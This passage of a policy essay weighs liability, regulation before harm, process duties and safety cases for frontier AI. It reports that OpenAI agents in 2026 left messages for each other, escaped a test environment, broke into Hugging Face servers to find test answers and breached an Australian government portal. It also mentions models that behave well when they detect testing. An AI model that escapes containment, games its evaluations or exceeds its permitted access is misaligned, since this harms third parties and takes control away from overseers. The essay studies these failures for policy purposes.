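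A developer could also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Alder might train its model to avoid small, visible deceptions without making it less likely to deceive people when the stakes were high. Weil acknowledged this danger in an online discussion and responded that punitive damages should depend heavily on whether the measures that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. That is the right condition, but to apply it, a jury would need a good theory of why models deceive people.

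### Using liability and regulation together

Economists have generally concluded that a state should use both liability and regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that combining them is usually better than relying on either alone. Liability works poorly when companies can't pay damages or can escape a lawsuit. Regulators don't know each company's circumstances, so they tend to impose one standard that is too strict for some and too lenient for others.

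A numerical example in the 1983 version shows how liability and regulation work together. Each company knows how much harm it could cause, from $10,000 to $100,000, but the regulator knows only the distribution. With regulation alone, the best rule requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies are also liable, and each has $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best required minimum falls to $70, because the threat of a lawsuit makes nearly all of them spend more than that. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of being sued, liability adds nothing to regulation, because it is too weak to make any company spend more than the required $86.12.

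For harms that a developer could pay for, such as a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, there is a case for a modest legal minimum with liability on top. A regulator that knows little about the best safeguards can then leave much of the choice of safeguards to the company. A $10 trillion catastrophe is closer to the case where the company has so little to lose, compared with the damage, that safety depends almost entirely on regulation.

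Shavell, however, assumes the regulator knows how much each dollar spent on care reduces the risk, and nobody knows that for loss of control. His analysis shows why liability fails when the stakes are too high, but a legislature can't use it to choose which safeguards to require instead. In an extended version, the company and the regulator each know something the other doesn't. A legal minimum is then most useful when companies underestimate a danger that only the regulator knows about, as they might if intelligence agencies knew a terrorist group was close to building a weapon.

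Disagreement about AI liability is mostly about how much to rely on it relative to regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments introduced proper regulation. Weil replied that liability should be central, but he accepts that direct rules may be necessary for openly published models and for protection against foreign hackers.

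Combining regulation with liability works only if obeying the regulator does not excuse a company from liability. Shavell observed that it generally doesn't, which gives companies a reason to do more than a weak rule requires. If legislators gave Alder immunity for following an early standard, they would remove that reason just when the standard was most likely to be wrong. Regulators can also make lawsuits more effective by collecting evidence. A victim who can obtain Alder's safety framework, test results and incident reports has a much better chance of proving what went wrong, and Alder knows this when it decides whether to buy the safeguard.

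## The case for enforcing before harm occurs

A court can order Alder to compensate a hospital for a day of lost business, but it can't order a virus back into the laboratory. People who want a regulator to act before anyone is hurt usually start from this difference. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI are irreversible.
2. Some of these harms may occur before safety practice matures.
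3. A competent agency takes years to build.
4. Competition discourages companies from holding back voluntarily.

If all four are true, a government that waits for safety best practices to mature may face a catastrophe with no law or staff to deal with it. Governments therefore need some enforcement power beforehand.

### Where each premise is weakest

Deaths are irreversible, and so is the publication of a model's weights. The largest losses would also exceed what any developer could pay. But delay can cause irreversible harm too. If Alder 5 would help researchers find a cancer drug a year sooner, blocking its release would mean that patients the drug could have saved die in that year. This is a serious objection to blocking a release, but not to requiring incident reports, which don't delay drug research. A legislature can also repeal a rule that proves too strict, in time to help later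 patients, though repeal may take a long time, as workplace exposure limits showed.

The second premise is only that harm may come early, and possible harm could justify almost any rule. Leicht (2024) wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that campaigners had left some officials more worried about AI-designed pathogens than the evidence justified. When studies then found limited risk, the campaigners lost credibility. But a lack of accidents is weak evidence of safety. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

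Europe's experience supports the third premise. The EU AI Act took effect in August 2024, and two years later the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff. Auditing capacity also takes time to build. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 delayed yearly audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The essay *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build this capacity now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI, because the technology advances within months.

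The best reply is that an agency can hire and learn without the power to punish. Britain's AI Security Institute has done both, and Leicht considers such institutes the main success of early AI policy. These institutes attracted far less opposition than binding laws and can advise legislators once the risks are clearer. However, an institute without powers learns only what companies choose to show it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened some users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

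*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites Uber's self-driving cars as an example of competition weakening safety. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside its rivals, and in 2018 the car killed a pedestrian. AI companies do sometimes hold back without a legal order. OpenAI locked away one of its models and delayed some training, but only after its models, mainly that one, had broken into another company's systems in July 2026. A harder objection is that a national law doesn't slow foreign rivals. It can bind those that want to sell in the country, but not a company that uses a dangerous model only in its own country.

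Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a regulator should have "some power", not that it should be able to judge Alder's filter or block Alder 5.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general version of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city planner in 1900 could easily have kept cars out of the centre, but could not foresee smog or the number of road deaths. A planner in 1970 knew about both, but by then people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

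Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long. It arises because AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

In Collingridge's dilemma, the problem with waiting is that society loses control of the technology, whereas in the evidence dilemma the main problem is the damage done in the meantime. The two dilemmas also suggest different remedies. Collingridge doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough, so he recommended choices that are easy to correct. For AI, this favours keeping a new model on the developer's own servers for a while before publishing its weights, since the developer can still withdraw it. It also favours rules that an agency can easily revise.

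The evidence dilemma is a reason to collect evidence faster. Researchers from many countries called for this in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes their shared views. They wrote that governments could greatly help safety research by setting up reporting systems that collect evidence from frontier developers.

### Whether thin evidence is a reason to wait

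Casper and colleagues make this case most fully. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing understanding.

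One paper lists 15 goals that a government could pursue at once, including model registration, internal and external risk assessments, records of computing use, shutdown procedures, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. As of February 2025, the United States and Britain each fully met only one, by having a government institute for AI. US state laws passed since then cover several more.

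Supporters of enforcement before harm occurs argue that relying on liability alone could reduce what anyone knows about the risk. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because a worried engineer's email can persuade a jury. A developer that fears liability and has no duty to keep records may therefore investigate less, or at least document less. If the law requires the records and lets courts compare them with other developers' records, leaving dangers undocumented is no longer the safer choice.

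Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay action. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without a thorough understanding. This history is a reason to look carefully at who is asking for delay, but a company with a selfish motive may still be right that a particular test doesn't work.

Casper and colleagues reply to the complaint about cost by noting that large developers had already promised many of these steps. This is convincing for registration, which takes little more than a form, but less so for outside risk assessments, which few people can do well. They also accept that ignorance may justify postponing substantive rules, so their argument supports the power to demand information and require plans much more than the power to judge safeguards or block releases.

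Leicht argues that laws aimed at technologies that don't exist yet tend to backfire politically. Companies face paperwork immediately, while people see no improvement in their lives, because the benefit is preventing a disaster years later. SB 1047 failed and left behind an organised opposition that knew which arguments worked. Leicht would have waited until the risks were more tangible, but he concedes that his argument is weaker if AI improves in sudden jumps, with no medium-sized accident to serve as a warning.

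When Leicht wrote this in December 2024, his examples of technology that did not yet exist included AI agents that could escape their users. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment some 19 months later, which is about as long as it takes to pass a law and set up an office to enforce it. But he was also right that smaller accidents would make legislation easier, so waiting for an accident works as long as it is mild. Australia, for example, announced plans for an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

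### A rule for deciding when to act

Suppose a legislature can adopt a safety rule now or wait three years for better practice. A simple calculation says to act now if

q × e × H > C + r × M.

- q is the chance of a catastrophe during the wait.
- e is the share of such catastrophes that the early rule would prevent.
- H is the loss from a catastrophe.
- C is the cost of complying during the wait.
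- r is the chance that the rule is wrong and persists anyway.
- M is the cost if that happens.

Suppose a $400 billion catastrophe has a 3 percent chance of happening over the three years, and requiring a certain filter would prevent a tenth of such catastrophes. The expected benefit is 0.03 × 0.1 × $400 billion, or $1.2 billion. If five developers each spend $20 million a year on the filter, compliance costs $300 million over the three years. If there is a 20 percent chance that a wrong rule persists and does $2 billion of damage, entrenchment adds an expected $400 million. The total expected cost is $700 million, which is less than the benefit, so the legislature should act. The table shows how the result changes when one number changes.

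| Change | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Act now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion | $0.7 billion | Yes |
| Catastrophe has a 1 percent chance | $0.4 billion | $0.7 billion | No |
| Rule prevents 5 percent of catastrophes | $0.6 billion | $0.7 billion | No |
| Wrong rule has a 50 percent chance of persisting | $1.2 billion | $1.3 billion | No |
| Compliance costs twice as much | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
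| Catastrophe costs $4 trillion | $12 billion | $0.7 billion | Yes |

These numbers are all invented, but they help identify what people disagree about. Two people can both oppose the filter rule, one because she thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and the other because he thinks the filter is useless, and a report of a near miss should change only the first person's mind.

Immature safety practices weaken the case for the filter rule in two ways, because they make the filter less likely to work and the rule more likely to be wrong. Doubling the compliance cost, which companies complain about most, doesn't change the answer here. Adding an expiry date or letting companies use an equivalent safeguard makes a wrong rule less likely to persist, so either could change the answer in the table's fourth row from "no" to "yes".

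A duty to report incidents needs to prevent far fewer catastrophes to be justified. Suppose it would prevent only 1 percent of them, by alerting other companies to a danger. The expected benefit is $120 million. If reporting costs each developer $2 million a year, the total compliance cost is $30 million, and the risk of being stuck with a badly designed form might add an expected $10 million. The benefit is then three times the cost, without counting the reports' value to whoever writes the next rule.

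The calculation stops being useful if H is close to infinite, as it may be for human extinction. Any rule with the slightest chance of helping then seems justified, however burdensome, even when two such rules contradict each other. The regulator still has to ask which rule would help most, and whether it would help at all, since e is negative for a rule that makes matters worse.

### An economic model of going slowly

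The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied a related choice. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society should adopt it in a given sector only if

extra output now > μ × λ × η × L.

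Here μ is the current belief that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology afterwards, and L is the future loss if the sector is stuck. The case for going slowly in this model depends entirely on irreversibility, because if every sector could switch back, η would be zero and society should adopt the technology wherever it produces more.

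The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems, and the more sectors should switch to the new technology. In one example, society starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the estimate falls to about 8 percent. The example assumes that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back after a disaster, and that the damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

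Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster technological growth should slow adoption in sectors where the possible damage is large. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also makes the losses grow faster. And when the technology promises enormous benefits far into the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. In sectors where the possible damage is small, they find that faster growth should speed up adoption.

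Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to ban it until a certain date in the sectors where it could do the most harm and allow it elsewhere. The regulator would have to know where the damage would be greatest, but not which safeguard works. The model therefore supports restricting some uses of AI more than it supports requiring Alder's filter.

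The main weakness of Acemoglu and Lensman's model is its assumption that people learn about the danger by waiting, however few of them use the technology. The two economists acknowledge that early use may teach people how to use it safely, which would justify some experiments. Much of what the public knows about AI agents that escape, for example, comes from accidents during testing. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse, and that nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters.

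In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, the economist Joshua Gans found that measures applied after harm occurs, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Their advantage shrinks when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

### What would have stopped the break-ins of 2026

Two accidents at OpenAI allow a more concrete test, because a regulator might have stepped in at several points in each. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that AI agents in training were leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents brought down an internal software service. Engineers rebuilt it and restarted the cyber evaluations, but the leaders handling the outage did not grasp the significance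 of what the team had seen in May.

By 11 July the agents had broken into servers at Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm didn't go off until 19 July, more than seven weeks after the first signs.

The Australian breach was smaller but took longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed it from emails tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patients' records. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed Services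 Australia on 10 September.

| Power | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Might have prevented it, if the duty covered the signs in May | Would have brought the warning forward by weeks |
| Punish false statements | No | No |
| Require a plan and adherence | Perhaps, if the plan covered internal tests | Perhaps, if the plan covered monitoring of internal agents |
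| Judge adequacy | Perhaps, if inspectors had examined the test environment | Perhaps, with the same condition |
| Block a release | No | No |
| Restrict a model in use | Only if it covered internal use and officials knew of the danger | No, because nobody had noticed |

The most disputed power, blocking a release, would not have helped in either case. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release, and the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The Australian breach also involved an internal agent without the usual safeguards.

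A reporting duty looks more useful, but the current ones wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack. California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the attack. The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 probably would have too, because it counted any loss of control that damaged property.

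Even those versions would mostly have applied after the break-in. To prevent it, the law would have had to cover agents that reach the internet without permission during a test. With a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would then have reported by mid-June, about a month before the attack. Even if a small agency hadn't understood the report, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write it and a lawyer check it, so the team's observation would probably have reached people with the authority to stop the tests.

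In Australia, a deadline to report within 72 hours of OpenAI's own record of the breach would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by two weeks. No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days before that record, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the breach. The government was slow too. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. A single office with people on duty to receive such reports could have cut that delay to hours, and its staff wouldn't have needed to know anything about training models.

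Physically isolating the test machines from the internet was probably the most reliable way to prevent the Hugging Face attack. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often isolate critical systems this way. OpenAI's test environment was connected to a service for downloading software, and the agents got out through it. An OpenAI employee also told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. A rule requiring developers to use physically isolated machines for hacking tests with reduced safeguards would have been prescriptive, but based on decades of practice outside AI.

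A test without internet access is less realistic, which is why Britain's institute had connected its own agents. Isolation would not have helped in Australia, where the agent needed the internet for its research. OpenAI would have had to watch the agent as it worked in that case, and methods for that are still new.

Both accidents did limited damage, which OpenAI could easily afford. They show that models can escape control before safety practices mature, but neither was the kind of irreversible catastrophe the preventive argument relies on. Booth observes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

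### The gene-splicing rules of 1976

Supporters of early enforcement can point to the rules on recombinant DNA, which began strict and loosened as evidence came in. American scientists developed the technique in 1973, cutting genes from one organism and inserting them into bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on how to resume.

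In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research, much of which it funded. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with airlocks. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. Some experiments were banned, such as inserting genes for powerful toxins. A university that broke the rules could lose its funding. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though many said they would.

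Researchers then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The results, published in 1979, showed that the virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. The NIH had already begun to relax the guidelines by then, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions or were exempt.

The strict early rules slowed some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to work with the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site. Its rival Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the rules restricted less, and produced human insulin first. But the delay lasted only a few years, and American biotechnology went on to lead the world.

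Several features of this history could carry over to AI. The NIH could revise its guidelines without asking Congress, which considered several bills on the subject in the late 1970s and passed none. The containment levels came from laboratories that already handled dangerous germs, much as a rule on isolated tests would come from nuclear plants. The NIH could ask for more caution at first because it could find out whether the caution was necessary.

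That last condition is harder to meet with frontier models. A model may behave well because it detects a test, which a mouse can't do. The standard laboratory bacterium also stayed much the same from year to year, so each reassuring result added to the last. A good result for Alder 5 is much weaker evidence about Alder 6, which may have abilities that no earlier model had. AI regulators may also have to tighten rules as well as relax them, and the NIH never had to impose tighter rules on a large industry that had come to depend on looser ones.

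The scientists were also mostly wrong about the danger. The guidelines could be loosened because the evidence was reassuring, so the history shows that strict rules don't have to become permanent, but not that they prevented a disaster. An AI agency could copy the method for a narrow risk. It could first require isolated machines for every hacking test with reduced safeguards, then let a developer connect a test to the internet after repeated trials showed that the developer's monitors caught agents instructed to escape in time.

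## Enforcing a developer's safety process instead of fixed rules

A law can require developers to use a specific technique, such as running risky hacking tests on isolated machines. For most other risks from frontier models, nobody is as confident about which safeguard to require, so legislators who want to act early need something other than a specific technique to enforce.

### Requiring a technique, a result or a process

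A government that wants safer sausages could order every factory to cook them at a certain temperature. It could instead test the finished sausages and fine any factory whose samples contain too much salmonella. Or it could require each factory to work out where its meat might become contaminated, then write and follow a plan to prevent that. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) calls the first approach technology-based regulation, the second performance-based, and the third, which is a process duty, management-based.

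They argued that the choice depends on how easily officials can measure the harm, and on how much companies differ from each other and change over time. If companies all work in much the same way for years, the government can study the problem once and require the best technique. If officials can measure the harm easily, they can set a limit and let each company find the cheapest way to meet it. If neither is true, officials can't name the right technique or tell which companies have achieved the right result. But each company knows a lot about its own operations, and a process duty makes it use that knowledge.

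American meat inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but some meat has to leave the factory before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required factories to list the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where they could control them, and set their own limit for each point. Factories also have to keep records, and whenever they exceed a limit, they have to correct the cause.

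OSHA, the workplace safety agency, adopted a similar rule for dangerous chemicals in 1992, after an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The rule covered more than 25,000 very different sites, and no laboratory test can show whether a site handles its chemicals safely.

Frontier AI is more like chemical manufacturing than sausage making, because a regulator can't wait for catastrophes to judge whether a developer is safe. But the roughly five frontier developers work in similar ways and differ much less than chemical plants do, so one rule might suit them all this year. That rule might no longer suit any of them next year, as their practices change. The case for a process duty is therefore weaker for practices that stay the same from one model to the next, such as protecting the weights, and legislators can reasonably specify some techniques for these practices.

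### Deciding what the law means before or after the fact

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which tell people in advance what they may do, and standards, which leave a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The duty of "reasonable care" in the final text of SB 1047 was also a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) points out that a rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because someone has to study the question first. A standard costs more to use, because people have to guess what a court would decide and the court then has to decide it. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

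A rule is therefore worth writing if it will settle enough cases before it becomes outdated. Suppose it costs $10 million to find out how long outside experts should attack a model's filter before release, and having a fixed answer saves $200,000 in fees per release. The rule pays for itself after 50 releases, which takes two and a half years if five developers each release four models a year. If the right answer changes after one year, the rule will have saved only $4 million, and a standard would have been cheaper.

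A safety framework can contain detailed rules that apply before a model is released, but the company writes them for itself. The company pays for the research, knows what it has promised, and can revise its promises as it learns more. The government doesn't have to know which rules are right, but it has little control over whether the company's rules are any good.

### Whether planning duties change what companies do

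The best evidence comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories under these laws with factories elsewhere over several years, using data on just over 31,000 in total. Factories that had to plan cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more, and they were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. An earlier version of the study, presented at a conference, estimated the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes).

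Massachusetts required factories to write plans for using less of a chemical, but didn't require them to carry the plans out. About 80 percent of the factories in one survey still reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified, according to Coglianese and Lazer. Using less of a chemical often saves money, so many managers only needed prompting to look for ways to do it.

The states chose whether to adopt the laws, and those that did may also have been fighting pollution in other ways. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) estimates that state programmes that offered technical help, grants and awards, or that charged reporting fees and penalties, cut the average factory's releases by 11 to 15 percent. Such programmes were running in the same period, so it is hard to be sure how much of the improvement came from planning.

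Factories also report their own releases. Bui and Kapon found that reporting fees and penalties changed the figures only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. A fall in total weight also may not mean less danger, because some chemicals are far more harmful per pound than others.

The larger difficulty in applying this to AI is that safeguards often lose money. Coglianese and Lazer described a company's decision with a simple model. Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan loses money. The company doesn't know M until it has planned, so it starts with an expected value, E(M). The expected penalty is P₁ for not planning, and P₂ for planning but not carrying out the plan. The company will plan if

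E(M) − C > −P₁,

and it will carry out the plan if

M > −P₂.

For toxic chemicals, M was often positive, so Massachusetts could leave P₂ at zero. But suppose the hypothetical company Alder finds that its model needs a safeguard that would cost $30 million in equipment and lost customers. M is then −$30 million, and Alder will install the safeguard only if it expects to lose more than $30 million by breaking its promise. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small by itself, though lawsuits and bad publicity could add to the expected loss.

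Food safety is a closer comparison, because precautions there often cost more than they save. Three years after seafood companies had to start writing safety plans, most still had plans that broke the rules. Inspectors visited once a year and usually checked one product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork.

Inspectors were always present in meat factories, but they only had the skills to check whether a factory followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. The two largest inspection offices said reviewing every plan could take up to five more years. An AI agency would have far fewer plans to review, but it would still need people who could judge their quality.

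### From a safety framework to a safety case

The American state laws list the topics a company's framework must cover but let the company decide what to say about them. The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets more requirements for how a company reasons about risk. Companies that sign its safety chapter must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards for each level.

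The company must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and may go ahead only if it is. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The company still chooses the risk levels and most of the safeguards, so its duty is still largely to follow a process, but that duty is harder to satisfy with a vague document than the state laws are.

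A safety case goes further. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to write them. Alder's safety case might start with the claim that Alder 5 will not give anyone significant help in making a dangerous virus. Biology students did better with the model than without it, so Alder can't argue that the model is incapable of helping. It has to argue instead that:

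- the filter stops nearly all dangerous requests;
- Alder will notice and close an attacker's account before the attacker gets past the filter;
- nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filter.

Alder has to support each claim with evidence, and a reviewer can look for the weakest claim. If Alder has tested its filter for months but has hardly thought about theft, the gap in its argument is obvious. A reviewer who saw only a long list of filter tests might miss it.

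However, a safety case can't supply evidence that doesn't exist, such as proof that a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. To write a good safety case, Alder would at least have to admit that this evidence is missing.

### Starting with principles and adding rules

The law could become more specific as safety practices mature. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended starting mainly with broad principles, such as that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Regulators and outside organisations would closely oversee how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently build their expertise. Over time, regulators would probably replace more of the principles with specific rules, such as a required protocol for testing a dangerous ability. Some requirements could be specific from the start.

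The proposal depends on seven assumptions. It assumes that risks from frontier models are changing quickly and people understand them poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve those practices. It also assumes that developers' interests differ from the public's, and that regulators lack expertise and information but are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The last assumption is that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues accepted that someone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more detailed rules.

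Most of the assumptions fit frontier AI well. The one about regulators' abilities is the most open to dispute, because Anthropic complained in 2024 that a new agency could not judge whether safeguards were adequate. A regulator can probably find flaws in a company's argument more easily than it can design the safeguards itself, but it still needs a standard to judge the argument by, and nobody has settled what would make Alder's filter good enough. The approach should therefore work better for cyberattacks, where tests are fairly informative, than for loss of control.

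It also requires more power than the American states have created, because nobody can enforce a principle that models must be safe without judging whether a developer's safety measures are adequate.

Coglianese reached a similar conclusion with a computer scientist in *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025). They argued that fixed guardrails are unrealistic for AI and that governments should use flexible process duties, which they compared to a leash. Part of the reason is that AI is so varied, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). That reason applies more to AI as a whole, from medical scanners to driverless cars, than to five companies building similar models. The leash comparison still applies to frontier AI because, as Coglianese and Crum pointed out, a leash protects people only if someone keeps a firm grip on the handle.

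### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Enforcing a company's own safety plan is simpler than judging the plan, but it can still be difficult, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

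The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework and therefore violated California's SB 53, which had taken effect the month before. The framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released such a model without those safeguards.

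OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

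Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. California's Attorney General could have sued, but his office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

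If the critics read the framework correctly, a prosecutor would only have to show that the safeguards were missing, because OpenAI had already put the model in the high category. If OpenAI read it correctly, the prosecutor would have to show that the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The prosecutor would then face the kind of unsettled scientific question that enforcing a company's own promise was supposed to avoid.

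It is also unclear whether ambiguity in a framework should count for or against the developer. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, because the writer could have made it clear. But they are reluctant to punish people for breaking an unclear law, and SB 53 gives a company's own framework some of the force of law. The statute lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. OpenAI, however, presented its statement as an explanation of what its framework had always meant.

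A legislature could give an unclear commitment its stricter meaning unless the company had clarified it before the release. Companies would then have a reason to look for ambiguities early, but also to promise less.

### What to do about weak plans

If a law enforces only the promises a company makes, the company has an incentive to make vague ones. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged violation especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets".

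Enforcing a company's plan can also discourage the company from looking for dangers. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company thinks that planning has a 10 percent chance of saving it $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 before its cost. But there is also a 10 percent chance that the company will discover a precaution that helps only the public, and that the regulator will make it spend $2 million on that precaution. This lowers the expected value of planning to −$100,000, so the company would rather not plan. If the law requires a plan, the company may leave out the expensive problem. Officials rely on the company's knowledge because they can't see such problems themselves, so the company can easily hide them.

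A regulator can make it harder to write an empty plan by listing what every plan must contain. Massachusetts asked factories for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal rule on chemical accidents was much more specific, requiring written instructions for eight subjects, including normal operation, emergency shutdown, and starting up again after an emergency shutdown. It left companies to decide what most of those instructions should say, but an inspector could easily see whether one was missing.

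A similar list could help with frontier AI. If the law had required a written procedure for restarting tests after an outage, the OpenAI engineers who restarted the cyber evaluations in July might have learned about the warning signs seen in May before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

But a list that is too detailed has the same problem as prescriptive rules, while one that is too vague is hard to enforce consistently and makes it easier for officials to excuse a company they favor.

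Even a complete plan may have little effect in practice. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argued that making food-safety plans mandatory had turned a useful tool into masses of paperwork for officials to review. It pointed out that the main danger from seafood was raw shellfish, especially contaminated oysters, and that the planning method offered no suitable point at which to control that danger.

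Safety cases can fail in the same way. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review three years later found that the aircraft's safety case had left about 40 percent of its hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Because the Nimrod had flown for decades, the people responsible had assumed it was safe. According to the review, a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

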